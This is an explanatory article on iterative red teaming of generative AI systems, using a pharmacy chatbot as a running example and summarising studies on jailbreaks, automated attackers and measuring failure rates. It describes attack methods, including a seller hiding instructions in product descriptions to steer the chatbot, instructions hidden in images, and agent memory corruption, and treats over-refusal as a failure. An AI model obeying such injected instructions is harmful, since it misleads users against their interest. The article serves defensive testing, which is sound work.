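# Iterative red teaming of AI systems: finding, measuring and fixing predictable failures

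## What iterative red teaming is and what it is meant to catch

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail, in order to find failures before they do harm. Iterative red teaming does this in rounds. In each round, testers look for ways in which an AI system goes wrong, and the team behind the system measures how often each failure occurs and changes the system to prevent it. The testers then try again on the changed version. Ideally, several rounds take place before release, but the same steps apply to failures discovered afterwards.

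Most current work of this kind concerns generative models, which produce text, images, sound or computer code in response to an input called a prompt. The large language models behind chatbots are the best-known example.

### One pass through the cycle

Suppose an online pharmacy builds a chatbot to answer questions about orders, deliveries and returns. Before launch, a tester plays a customer who is tracking a parcel and asks in passing whether two painkillers are safe together. The chatbot recommends a dangerous combination.

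The tester tries other medicines, ages and wordings, and finds that the chatbot tends to give confident dosing advice whenever a question about an order touches on how to take the product. This pattern is a failure mode, which is a describable way of going wrong that covers many individual bad outputs. If the team fixed only the first answer, say by blocking the name of one painkiller, the chatbot would still tend to give dosing advice in the other cases.

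Next, to measure how often the chatbot fails, the team writes 200 questions of this kind and asks each one five times. A pharmacist marks the 1,000 answers, acting as the judge (the person or model that decides whether an output counts as harmful). Forty answers are dangerous, so the defect rate (the share of sampled outputs at or above a chosen severity level) is 4%.

The team then instructs the model to refer dosing questions to a pharmacist, and adds a filter that checks each answer before the customer sees it. On the same 200 questions, again asked five times each, the chatbot now gives three dangerous answers. But it also refuses to tell one customer in ten whether a prescription has shipped. Refusing a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal. The team loosens the filter, measures dangerous answers and over-refusals again, and hands the chatbot back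 to the testers. They soon find that the dosing advice returns when the customer writes in Polish, so a second round begins.

A regression is any loss of safety in a later version, such as the chatbot giving dosing advice again after a fix. The time to fix runs from a stated starting point, such as the tester's report, to a fix that somebody has checked.

Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications* recommends much the same order to developers: open-ended exploration, then a list of harms with definitions and examples, then guided testing against that list, with and without the product's safeguards. Testers add new harms to the list as they find them. Repair is the step firms find easiest to drop. Experts told Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, that some firms skip it entirely in their eagerness to deploy (*Red Teaming for GenAI Harms*,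 2024). In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) regard an exercise as mere performance unless the organisation tracks what it found, fixes it and verifies that the fix has caused no new problem.

### Why one test is not enough

Generative models usually choose their output partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer on one try and a dangerous one on the next. If a chatbot fails on a question 4% of the time, a tester who asks it once will probably see nothing wrong, while asking twenty times gives a 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%, chance of seeing a failure. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic showed testers two candidate replies at every turn of a conversation, which doubled the opportunities to catch a harmful one.

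So a clean answer is weak evidence of safety. A single bad answer shows that a failure is possible but gives almost no information about how common it is, and Microsoft asks teams to make that plain in their reports. The prevalence of a harm is how often it occurs in a stated population of uses, such as all conversations in a week. The pharmacy's 4% doesn't measure prevalence, because the team chose its 200 questions for being risky. If one conversation in 500 contains such a question, and the chatbot fails on 4% of them, the harm occurs in about one conversation in 12,500.

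Another difficulty is that the range of possible inputs is unlimited, and the number of attacks testers try is a poor guide to how much of that range they have covered. Ganguli and colleagues collected 38,961 attacks from 324 paid members of the public, a very large number at the time. The models had been trained partly on Python code, but the researchers saw no attack that tried to obtain harmful code. In their own informal testing, they also found a successful kind of attack, based on role play, that was missing from the collection. About 80% of the attacks came from roughly 50 people, some of whom filled in the same template repeatedly.

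Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined and let each tester decide what counted as harm. Afterwards they had three reviewers rate a sample of 1,000 attacks for success, and measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.32 on a five-point scale with the original tester included. The highest value was 0.55, when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure and excluded the original tester.

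Automated judges have not removed the problem. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 5 developed their own definition of harm while 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition or left the matter to the judging model. The researchers then ran eight automated judges over identical outputs. On 1,040 responses to one type of attack, all eight agreed about 928, nearly all of which they passed as harmless. The remaining 112 included 39 of the 48 responses that a human annotator had marked as harmful, so the judges disagreed mostly where it mattered. One judge even rated the newer of two models as clearly more vulnerable than the older, while another leaned the other way. (A single annotator supplied the human labels, which makes them a reference point and no more.)

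In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) separate risks whose definition is disputed, such as hate speech, from risks they regard as unacceptable in any context, such as leaks of private information. Of the 104 papers they sorted, 69 dealt only with the disputed kind. The pharmacy's dangerous combination leaves little room for dispute. People could disagree more about whether an accurate dose with no suggestion to consult a pharmacist is a failure, so the team has to write down a rule for such answers before it can count failures.

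### Which failures the cycle should catch

Many failures, like the one in the pharmacy example, involve users who mean no harm. Ofcom cites Google's AI search summaries, which gave users the false advice that eating rocks can be healthy. The regulator distinguishes ordinary use from deliberate misuse and from attempts to get past safety filters, and suggests that testers plan for all three. Microsoft took a similar approach with its Bing chatbot, having testers act as both regular users and attackers.

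A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training or filters should prevent, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, and the system follows them against its user's interest. For instance, a seller might plant text in a product description so that the pharmacy's chatbot steers customers towards that seller's goods. Testers usually summarise results against attacks as an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the unwanted behaviour, under stated rules for what counts as an attempt and as a success.

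The distinction between users and attackers affects which failures firms fix. One expert told Ofcom that firms are less likely to act on a failure that appears only after a very long exchange, say more than 20 interactions, because ordinary users do not behave that way. This seems reasonable for accidental harms, but it is a much worse reason to ignore a jailbreak, because an attacker who has found one can reuse it or share it.

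Failures also differ in where they arise. The pharmacy's dangerous answer might come from the model itself, from an outdated leaflet that the software fetched for the model, or from a web page that cut off the last line of the answer, where the warning was. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that most AI systems wrap one or more models in many layers of ordinary software, and that attackers target the weakest part. Components that are safe separately can be unsafe together, but engineers can also build a secure product around an insecure model if they use the right controls.

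That second possibility matters because flaws in models are hard to remove. Programmers often close a conventional security hole with a small change to the code. But Sinha and colleagues note that researchers have made little progress in more than a decade of work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool an image classifier. They advise teams to treat such a weakness as a class, record each exploit separately, and put further layers of defence around the model.

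Developers have the least excuse for predictable failures, which are those that somebody could have named in advance from earlier systems, known attacks or the intended use. Bad medical advice from a pharmacy's chatbot is a clear example. The definition is somewhat loose, because almost any failure looks predictable if it is described broadly enough. For a search engine, "false health advice" would have been an obvious entry on a list of things to test, even though nobody is likely to have listed advice to eat rocks. The fair test is probably whether a reasonable list of harms, drawn up before release, would have led testers to the failure.

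### How the term reached AI

The name "red teaming" comes from war games. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop simulation with blue pieces for Prussian forces and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, ran simulations for the government in which the red team represented the Soviet Union. Majumdar and colleagues trace red teaming in computing to the US National Security Agency, which in the 1980s had independent evaluators play attackers against classified systems. In the 1990s such specialists were usually called "tiger teams".

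People disagreed about what "red teaming" meant well before it was applied to AI. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), written for the US Secretary of Defense, acknowledged the different views and chose a broad definition that covered stand-ins for an adversary (including teams that attack computer systems), devil's advocates, and advisers who offer independent judgement. The board also thought that a red team becomes marginal if nobody has a process for considering its findings and acting on them in time.

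Early work on language models included repair in the definition of red teaming. Dinan and colleagues published a "build it, break it, fix it" study of offensive dialogue in 2019, and Microsoft later described a "break-fix" cycle for its Phi-3 models. Ganguli and colleagues defined red teaming as probing a model for harmful outputs and then updating the model to avoid them. While attacking one model, their testers chose the more harmful of its replies, and the researchers used these choices to train a second model to score harmfulness. They then used the scores to build safer versions of the first model, which testers attacked in turn.

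The term spread quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within a year, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise until then. In October 2023, a US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used the term eight times and defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". This definition no longer included fixing the flaws. By July 2024, according to Ofcom, every major model developer claimed to do some form of red teaming.

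Exercises described as red teaming varied a great deal. Feffer and colleagues examined six published ones, some with a single round and others with several. All six found problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision against release. Outsiders often could not tell whether the developer had fixed the problems, and the researchers concluded that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater".

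At least two proposals would tighten the practice in different ways. Sinha and colleagues want AI red teaming to become a branch of computer security red teaming, with realistic imitation of adversaries and formal rules of engagement. They also report the opposing view, that AI is fundamentally different from other software and needs its own institutions for disclosing flaws. Majumdar and colleagues agree that the field should learn from security, but they object to treating red teaming as purely adversarial. They would have teams question a system's purpose and design before anyone builds it. A team that only imitates attackers could easily miss a case like the pharmacy's honest customer, but questioning everything may make it hard to tell when the work is finished.

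### Red teaming and benchmarking

A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs, usually scored automatically. Ofcom describes a safety benchmark from the consortium MLCommons that contains more than 43,000 prompts in 13 categories of harm. Because every system gets the same inputs, anyone can compare one model or version with another. But a fixed set covers only the failures that its designers thought of. Red teamers look for other failures and can follow up a suspicious answer or change their approach as they learn, which makes results hard to compare between exercises.

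Ganguli and colleagues got different results from the two methods. In earlier work, they had given a model sample dialogues to make it helpful, honest and harmless, and this had reduced toxic output on a fixed set of prompts. When human testers attacked the model, the dialogues made no discernible difference to their success. The researchers suspected that the fixed prompts were less adversarial. Similarly, in all six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, red teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

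But red teaming alone cannot show that a fix worked. If the pharmacy's testers find ten dangerous answers before the fix and four after it, the chatbot may be safer, or the testers may have had less time. Each discovery therefore becomes a fixed test, in effect a small private benchmark, that is run on both versions. Testers then need to probe the system again, because developers can tune it to a fixed test without curing the underlying failure. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, recommend periodic rounds to check whether updates have opened new weaknesses or undone earlier fixes. They add field testing, in which researchers observe people using a system over several sessions, to learn how far failures extend into regular use.

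Researchers do not always distinguish red teaming from benchmarking. AdvBench, a fixed list of 520 harmful behaviours, is the dataset that appears most often in the red-teaming papers Wan and colleagues reviewed. Running attacks against that list is closer to benchmarking, and a low attack success rate on it is no evidence about kinds of harm the list leaves out.

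## Choosing what to test and running a round

Testers mostly find the kinds of failure they look for, so a round starts with a list of kinds to test for. The team can write most of this list before testing begins, by considering possible harms, past incidents, known attacks, and what the system can do where it will be used.

### Listing predictable failures

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which has tested more than 100 generative AI products, prefers to start with a harm and work back to how it could happen. The alternative is to start with a catalogue of attacks, which is easy to find.

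With the online pharmacy's chatbot, one serious harm would be someone else learning which medicines a customer takes. For that to happen, the chatbot has to show an order to the wrong person. It might accept an order number as proof of identity, even though the number is printed on every parcel's label. An attacker might talk it into skipping the identity check. Or a couple might share an account, and a man who asks about his own parcel might learn about his wife's prescription. The last case involves no attack, so a team working from a catalogue of jailbreaks would probably miss it.

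Incidents at other companies are an easy source of entries for the list. Sauter's *OWASP Red Teaming* mentions Air Canada, whose chatbot misinformed a passenger about refunds on bereavement fares. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible. The pharmacy has a refund policy too, so false promises of refunds go on the list.

The team then goes through the known families of attack and checks whether each could reach the chatbot. The chatbot reads product descriptions that outside sellers write, so the team keeps prompt injection on the list. It does not learn from customers' messages, so the team can cross off attempts to corrupt its training through chat. Some organisations skip known attacks instead. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who do red teaming or work closely with it. One recalled a manager who told testers to use their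 imaginations and skip any strategy already described online, because the engineers would have fixed it. Flaws in models are hard to remove, so this approach can easily miss predictable failures.

A system's abilities matter because some failures require a capable model. An attacker gains nothing by putting a forbidden request in a simple code if the model can't read it, but a more capable model may decode the request and comply. So switching to a better model can by itself add to the pharmacy's list. Giving the chatbot new powers adds to it too. Once the chatbot can cancel orders, a misunderstanding that used to produce a confusing reply can leave somebody without insulin. The place of use also matters, because a made-up dose that could hurt a pharmacy customer does little harm in a tool for writing crime novels.

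The list will soon be too long for the time available. Suppose the pharmacy's team has 40 entries and ten working days. It would be sensible to test for dangerous doses before false refunds, even if refund errors are more common, and to list every untested entry in the final report. Otherwise readers may assume that the untested failures don't happen.

### Microsoft's scheme for describing a failure

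An entry such as "prompt injection" is too vague to test. Microsoft's red team breaks each case into five parts. The table shows these parts for the case of a dishonest seller on the pharmacy's site.

| Part | What it records | The pharmacy example |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model or whole product under test | The chatbot, the product pages it reads and the ordering software |
| Actor | The person whom testers imitate, hostile or not | A seller of food supplements |
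| Techniques | How the actor goes about it | The seller hides instructions to the chatbot in a product description |
| Weakness | What makes the failure possible | The model does not reliably separate text it should report from instructions it should follow, and nothing checks its recommendations |
| Impact | The harm that follows | The chatbot steers customers with a prescription for iron tablets towards a supplement that does not treat their condition |

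When describing attack techniques, Microsoft separates the broad stages of an attack, such as gathering information about the target, from the methods used at each stage. Where possible, its testers match both to two public catalogues from the non-profit MITRE. ATT&CK covers attacks on computer systems in general, and ATLAS covers attacks on AI.

Separating weakness from impact helps with repairs. The pharmacy may be unable to fix the model's susceptibility to hidden instructions, but it can prevent this particular impact by letting the chatbot recommend only products that match the customer's prescription. The scheme also covers accidents. In the case of the honest customer who asks about painkillers, the actor means no harm and the "technique" is an ordinary question.

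Microsoft has published five cases in this form. In one, testers got a model to produce hazardous content by putting their instructions in an image instead of the text. In another, they connected a language model to speech software to see whether it could run a scam by voice without human help. They also examined how a chatbot answered people in distress, and whether an image generator showed bosses as men and secretaries as women when the prompt didn't specify gender. The fifth case had little to do with AI. A video-processing product contained an outdated component that could have let an attacker reach the company's internal systems.

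### Who should do the testing

The dangerous painkiller advice looked like any other helpful answer, and many testers would have missed the danger. Domain experts are there to catch such errors, but they are worse at predicting how people will react to a machine. An engineer working on a therapy chatbot told Ren and colleagues that psychologists had helped guide the product. The standard psychological questionnaires were sound, but users were often confused or dissatisfied when a chatbot sent them, and impatient with long ones.

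Ordinary users contribute realistic questions, including vague, misspelt and badly timed ones. Few of the red teamers in the Chinese study drew on user research. When interviewers asked whom they were trying to protect, the red teamers gave vague answers that differed from one person to the next. Some tried to imagine the user's point of view, and one company recruited particularly aggressive users to act as attackers. Both are poor substitutes for watching real users, such as a 75-year-old trying to reorder blood pressure tablets. But ordinary users often can't tell when an answer is wrong, so an expert has to read what they collect. Ordinary users also tend to repeat themselves, as Anthropic's paid crowd testers did with their templates.

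Testers who speak other languages can find failures like the pharmacy's Polish one. According to Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, published in July 2026, no single internal team can fully supply the languages, regional knowledge and specialist skills needed to find many of the most serious failures. Microsoft has given money to 18 university labs on six continents and is recruiting a network of outside specialists to join its own tests. Pistorius (2026) reports that one gift, to the University of Washington, was $25,000 with no conditions. It is too early to know what either effort will find. For the pharmacy, a Polish-speaking pharmacist would be a better tester than a translator, because Polish customers may ask about brands that aren't in the chatbot's leaflets.

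Paid competitors are persistent, and some have unexpected talents. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the best performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Contestants then mainly tried to fool chatbots. They now attack agents, which browse the web and take actions for a user, and these attacks take more technical skill to set up. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the pool of capable and willing people has shrunk as a result, though he thinks a newcomer can still become competent without years of experience. Contestants work towards the organiser's definition of a win, so they are unlikely to look for harms the organiser left out, or for accidents that happen to honest customers.

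A team's own staff know the system best, but that knowledge can narrow their thinking. One researcher in the Chinese study said that red teamers who know how a model was trained lean towards bugs that follow from the training, and so walk into the defenders' trap. Professional background has a similar effect. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who create or reuse datasets for red teaming, all trained in computer science. Twenty saw the work as searching a vast space of possible prompts, and the other two saw it as detecting bad content. Nineteen of the 22 studied only single prompts with single replies, an approach that would miss a chatbot that refuses at first but complies by the fifth message. Only three worked in industry, so company teams may well behave differently, but companies often use academic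 datasets in their tests.

A small team has to choose whom to hire. The pharmacy needs the pharmacist first. After that, a few real customers would probably add more than a second security specialist, because most of the serious entries on its list involve honest mistakes.

### Automated attackers and PyRIT

Software can try far more prompts than people can. Microsoft's PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Tool), released as open-source software in 2024, is a well-known example. Testers give it a goal or a set of starting prompts. PyRIT then sends prompts to the target, altering them first if necessary, for example by translating them into another language. A scorer, often a language model, rates each reply. In more complex set-ups, an attacker model uses the reply and its rating to write a revised prompt, and repeats this until it succeeds or reaches a limit. Newer systems need less programming.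 *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes one in which testers state their goal in ordinary language.

Scoring is the difficult part. Microsoft's testers found that language models could judge whether a reply contained hate speech or explicit sexual content, but were less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine, cybersecurity and chemical or biological weapons. The company still relies on experts in those fields.

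Suppose PyRIT puts 5,000 dosing questions to the pharmacy's chatbot overnight. A pharmacist who needs a minute per answer would take 83 hours to read them all. If the scorer flags 150 answers, the pharmacist can read those in two and a half hours, but nobody has checked the other 4,850. So the pharmacist also reads 200 of the unflagged answers, chosen at random, and finds four dangerous ones. That 2% rate suggests the scorer missed roughly 97 dangerous answers in total. The tool was still useful, but a report based only on its flags would have greatly undercounted the dangerous answers.

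In the Chinese study, 11 of 15 red teamers had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the available ones, which they described as inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. One tester got good results from a more modest use of AI. He had a chatbot rewrite scarce examples of convincing misinformation into many variants, and his colleagues adopted the method.

It is hard to tell whether people or machines are better at red teaming. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that open contests mix experts with beginners, which lowers the average human success rate, and that an automated attempt costs far less than a human one. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes manual testing as still critical for discovering new kinds of attack. A reasonable division of labour is for people to find a failure and software to explore its variations.

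### Running the round

The most recent general procedure is the *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), released on 20 October by OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance. The manual has eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described the phases in July, when a draft was open for comment. In reconnaissance, testers learn how the target is built and defended, for instance by working out its model family from the way it refuses requests. In attack surface mapping, they chart every point at which somebody can reach or influence the system. In the persistence phase, they check whether an attack can outlast a single chat, for example by corrupting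 an agent's memory.

These terms come from computer security, and some fit poorly for a team worried about bad medical advice. But the same order of work applies to accidental failures.

Testers first need a copy of the product that behaves like the real one but can't hurt anybody. The pharmacy would use the same model, instructions, filters and product pages as the live service, with invented customers and orders. Testers who see only the chat window are in the same position as most attackers. Somebody also needs the system's internal logs to trace a bad answer to the model, an old leaflet or a faulty filter. Agents need more care because they can act outside the test. Gray Swan builds simulated environments, tries to break out of them, brings in outsiders to do the same, and monitors what the agents do. It limits access to models without safeguards to vetted participants who sign non-disclosure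 agreements.

Next, the team writes a policy on what counts as a failure. The pharmacist might define four levels. An answer that refers the customer to a pharmacist scores 0, and a correct dose without a referral scores 1. Wrong advice that is unlikely to injure anyone scores 2, and advice that could cause serious injury scores 3. The team counts scores of 2 and above as failures, and counts refusing to discuss a delivery as a different kind of failure. Before the round begins, two people score the same 20 answers separately and rewrite any rule they disagree on.

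A policy can also be so narrow that testers follow it instead of using their judgement. An outside expert who tested a Chinese government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would reproduce any of them. At a social media company, a team of four divided up a list of keywords and discussed nothing beyond it. Testing only for listed words may satisfy a regulator, but the pharmacy's chatbot could recommend a fatal dose without using any word on the list.

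The instructions that organisers give testers also affect the results. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that instructions varied in thirteen ways, including length, definitions of harm and the time allowed, which ran from thirty minutes to two weeks. The researchers then took instructions from five real exercises and had a language model rewrite each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. The least detailed version might mention only physical harm, the next loss of life, and the most detailed a particular poison. The same attacker model produced 100 attacks from each of the 45 resulting texts, and the researchers tried these attacks on five target models.

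Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not. The success rate was 15.1% when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7% when they did not. But the examples and definitions were already in the five original texts, so other differences between those texts could explain part of these gaps. The results on detail are more reliable because the researchers varied the level of detail themselves. On the largest target model, asking for attacks involving loss of life instead of physical harm in general cut the success rate from 13.9% to 5.1%, apparently because the narrower requests triggered refusals. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions worked best across the five models.

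No single style of instruction works best everywhere, so it makes sense to give some testers a broad brief and others a narrow one. The pharmacy still needs definitions, despite the lower success rate with them, because it can't recognise a failure without one. It could withhold the finer points from testers during exploration and apply them when scoring. The report should include the instructions, since a success rate is hard to interpret without them.

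During exploration, testers work through the list but also get time to follow up anything odd. The contents of the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2024) suggest a sensible progression, from attack scenarios to individual prompts and then to the entire system. Long conversations are worth testing in separate sessions, since testers in a hurry tend to start over after each refusal.

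Organisers also have to look after the people who read the worst output. Most of the companies in the Chinese study offered no formal psychological support. At one, managers gradually moved the job of reviewing AI-generated pornography from men to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. Rotating such work and letting people decline it would be the minimum protection.

Suppose after five days the pharmacy's testers have logged 43 suspicious conversations. Somebody other than the original tester reruns each one ten times, and 31 fail again at least once. The team should keep the other 12, even though they may have been flukes, because ten reruns will usually miss a failure that occurs 4% of the time. Longer conversations are awkward to rerun, because the chatbot may answer the first message differently and make the tester's second message irrelevant. The person rerunning the conversation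 can send the original messages anyway or adapt them, and should note which they did.

The team then groups the 31 confirmed conversations into failure modes, by cause where it can find one. Fourteen contain dosing advice in reply to a question about an order. Nine repeat an error from one outdated leaflet, five reveal an order to someone who shares the account, and three promise refunds that the pharmacy doesn't give. Sorting by topic would have put the dosing and leaflet cases together under "medical advice", although they need different fixes.

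A good description of a failure mode should let testers predict new failures. If a tester writes ten new questions from the description alone and none of them produces the failure, the description is probably wrong. The number of failures found of each type is weak evidence of which type is most common, because it depends on where people looked.

For each failure mode, the record has to let a stranger repeat the test. It should contain:

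- the full conversation, with any documents or images that the system read
- the date, the exact version of the model and product, the settings, and which filters were on
- the number of attempts and the number of failures
- the score, who gave it, and under which version of the policy
- the five parts of Microsoft's scheme, with "unknown" where the cause is unclear

Version numbers are easy to forget and often impossible to recover, especially if the pharmacy rents its model from a supplier that updates it without notice. Common standards for such records are still developing. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) announced joint work with the US standards institute NIST on shared datasets and workflows to make adversarial tests more systematic and easier to reproduce.

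At the handover, each failure mode gets a named owner with the authority to change the relevant part of the product. The leaflet problem goes to whoever maintains the documents, and the shared accounts problem goes to the team that runs the login system. It helps if the engineers watch the failure happen and both sides agree beforehand on the test a fix must pass. According to NeuralTrust, the OWASP draft pairs every confirmed attack with a way to detect it, and adds successful attacks to the automatic tests that run whenever programmers change the software.

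In some companies the same people attack and repair the system, so there is no handover. One engineer in the Chinese study described a team whose members attacked different parts of an app each day, then identified where and how to fix the problems. This saves time, but people who have to fix the problems they find have a reason to search less thoroughly.

### What happens when testing starts late

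Many organisations leave red teaming until the product is nearly finished. In the study by Ren and colleagues, eleven participants said it began after developers had built the software, and four said it began just before release. By then, a serious finding threatens the launch date. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that they should let the defenders win, because it would avoid a lot of trouble later.

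Another tester worked on weather prediction software. His team found a way to pause the sensors that supplied the AI system, and also produced false reports of weather disasters. Managers at first thought the reports might be useful for promotion on social media, but later became furious and ordered the attacks to stop. The tester said the defence team could not fix the flaw, which was in the system's architecture.

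Red teams were often too weak to insist. On one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers, and on another the red team was four part-time interns.

Late testing probably favours repairs added on top of the product over changes to its design. The day before launch, the pharmacy can still replace a leaflet or add an instruction or a filter, though it may not have time to check for over-refusal. But if the chatbot treats an order number as proof of identity, the real remedy is a new login process, which might take a month. The pharmacy would probably have the chatbot ask for a postcode as well, even though that is also on the parcel.

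The evidence for this is suggestive. Ren and colleagues did not count how many findings led to fixes and had no comparison group of teams that started early. More than half of their participants had under a year of red-teaming experience, and testers may be inclined to blame managers when their findings are not acted on. Still, the participants' accounts are specific and fit what experts told Ofcom.

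Ren and colleagues recommend red teaming throughout development. Late tests are still needed, because some failures appear only when all the parts are in place. Starting earlier might have changed little at one e-commerce firm in their interviews, because the firm had little incentive to fix what the tests found. An engineer there said it aimed to be the second-least compliant in AI safety, on the theory that regulators would go after the worst offender.

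### Testing more than the model

Starting earlier also lets a red team question the plan itself, as Majumdar and colleagues recommend. They argue that current exercises focus on flaws in models and neglect the software, organisations and people around them. They propose red teaming across seven stages instead: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement.

At inception, the red team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all, who might suffer from the solution, and what the system must never do. The pharmacy might ask, for example, whether a chatbot for tracking parcels has to discuss medicines. If it doesn't, a tracking page with a link to a pharmacist would avoid most of the dosing failures at almost no cost. During design, the team would ask how parts of the system could interact badly, whether customers will rely on it too much, and whether staff will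 be able to monitor it. Retirement needs review too, because the pharmacy would still hold thousands of conversations about its customers' illnesses.

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, raises a related objection, based on 26 interviews and observation of three public events. In most exercises with generative AI, organisers invite a group of critical thinkers to make a system misbehave, then use the results to improve it and to test future models. Members of the public who take part can therefore judge only what a company has already built, with no say in whether or how to build it, and the company usually decides which behaviour counts as a problem. The researchers see value in such events as public education, but they want people's everyday experience of harm from AI to inform development from an early stage. They also want a broader public discussion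 of how much safety people can reasonably expect.

The criticism that red teams look only at models is true of some but not all. Microsoft's outdated video component was a fault in ordinary software, and its test with people in distress concerned users as much as technology. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) already separated the model from its implementation, the wider system, and the behaviour of people and agents once the product is running. The criticism fits well for the dataset builders Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, because they tended to overlook the context of use and the differences between users.

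The objection about the public is harder to answer, because hiring more varied testers doesn't give the public any control over the list. The pharmacy could partly address it by showing its plan to a patients' group before development starts, asking which failures its members fear most, and reporting back on the ones it decided not to test. Patients might well rank a leaked prescription above a wrong dose, though the pharmacist would not.

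Widening the scope leaves less time for testing. A red team with ten days can't question the business model, interview patients and also try 5,000 prompts, and neither Majumdar and colleagues nor Singh and colleagues measured whether broader exercises prevent more harm. A workable compromise is to hold a short meeting at the start of the project with a pharmacist, an engineer, a lawyer and a few customers, which can remove whole groups of failures from the design. The testers can then spend their ten days on the failures that remain.

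## Measuring how often a failure occurs on test prompts

In their round, the pharmacy's testers confirmed 14 conversations in which the chatbot answered a question about an order with dosing advice. To measure how often this happens, the team builds a fixed test. They define the failure, collect many varied prompts that could trigger it and sample several answers to each. A judge marks the answers, and the team reports the share that fail, along with the uncertainty. Choices at several of these steps can double or halve the measured failure rate.

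### Defining the failure

The easiest rule is to count every non-refusal as a failure, because software can easily detect refusals. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) first used this rule to score jailbreaks that software had evolved against models in Google's Gemma family. The November 2026 revision counts only responses that a judge marked as both non-refusing and harmful. Under the new rule, success rates fell from 34% to 69%, depending on the model, to between 12% and 34%.

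The old rule was even more misleading when Mitra took attacks evolved for one model and replayed them on another. It overstated harmful success by a factor of 6 to 16, because the second model often answered but its answers were seldom harmful. The rule would be useless for the pharmacy, whose chatbot is supposed to answer most questions.

*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how the data company Scale AI scores requests and responses separately. Graders first rate how harmful the request is from the prompt alone, because seeing a dangerous response would make the request look malicious and seeing a harmless one would make it look innocent. They then rate how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to supply. A user who receives working attack code only has to find a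 target, while one who receives an explanation of the attack also has to write the code.

The two scores together determine the finding's severity, from medium to critical. A working scanning tool is a medium finding if the user asked to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a target. Graders score the conversation as a whole, because attackers split a job into pieces that each look harmless. Graders also count over-refusals as failures.

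The pharmacy could use this idea, because the four-level policy from the testing round covers only the answer. Telling a parent with a feverish child the maximum dose of paracetamol is useful, but giving the same answer to a customer who has just hinted at an overdose is a serious failure. The policy would put both answers at the same level.

Scale used a simpler method for its published rates. In September 2026, it gave six models 1,849 prompts, and a language model marked each response that was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The worst model, which anyone can download, failed on 44% of the prompts. Every closed model from a leading developer failed on less than 16%, and the best two failed on less than 1%. Each prompt was a single message, so these figures don't cover attackers who split a request across several messages.

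### Writing prompts and sampling answers

The pharmacy's team now writes 400 questions about orders that also involve how to take a product. It can build them from templates, for example by combining 20 medicines with five kinds of customer and four ways of asking. This is quick, but the 400 questions share only four wordings, so the team adds misspelt questions, long ones and some in Polish for variety.

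Someone also has to check that each prompt can reveal the failure. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft inspected 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a large jailbreak study. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts on political activities, only one clearly called for an answer that would break OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. The original study had reported an attack success rate of over 80% in that category, but a model that answers these prompts isn't necessarily unsafe.

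The team asks each of its 400 questions five times, with the same settings as the live product, and the judge marks 80 of the 2,000 answers as failures. The observed defect rate is 4%. The usual 95% interval for a proportion is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the observed rate and n is the number of answers. This gives 3.1% to 4.9%.

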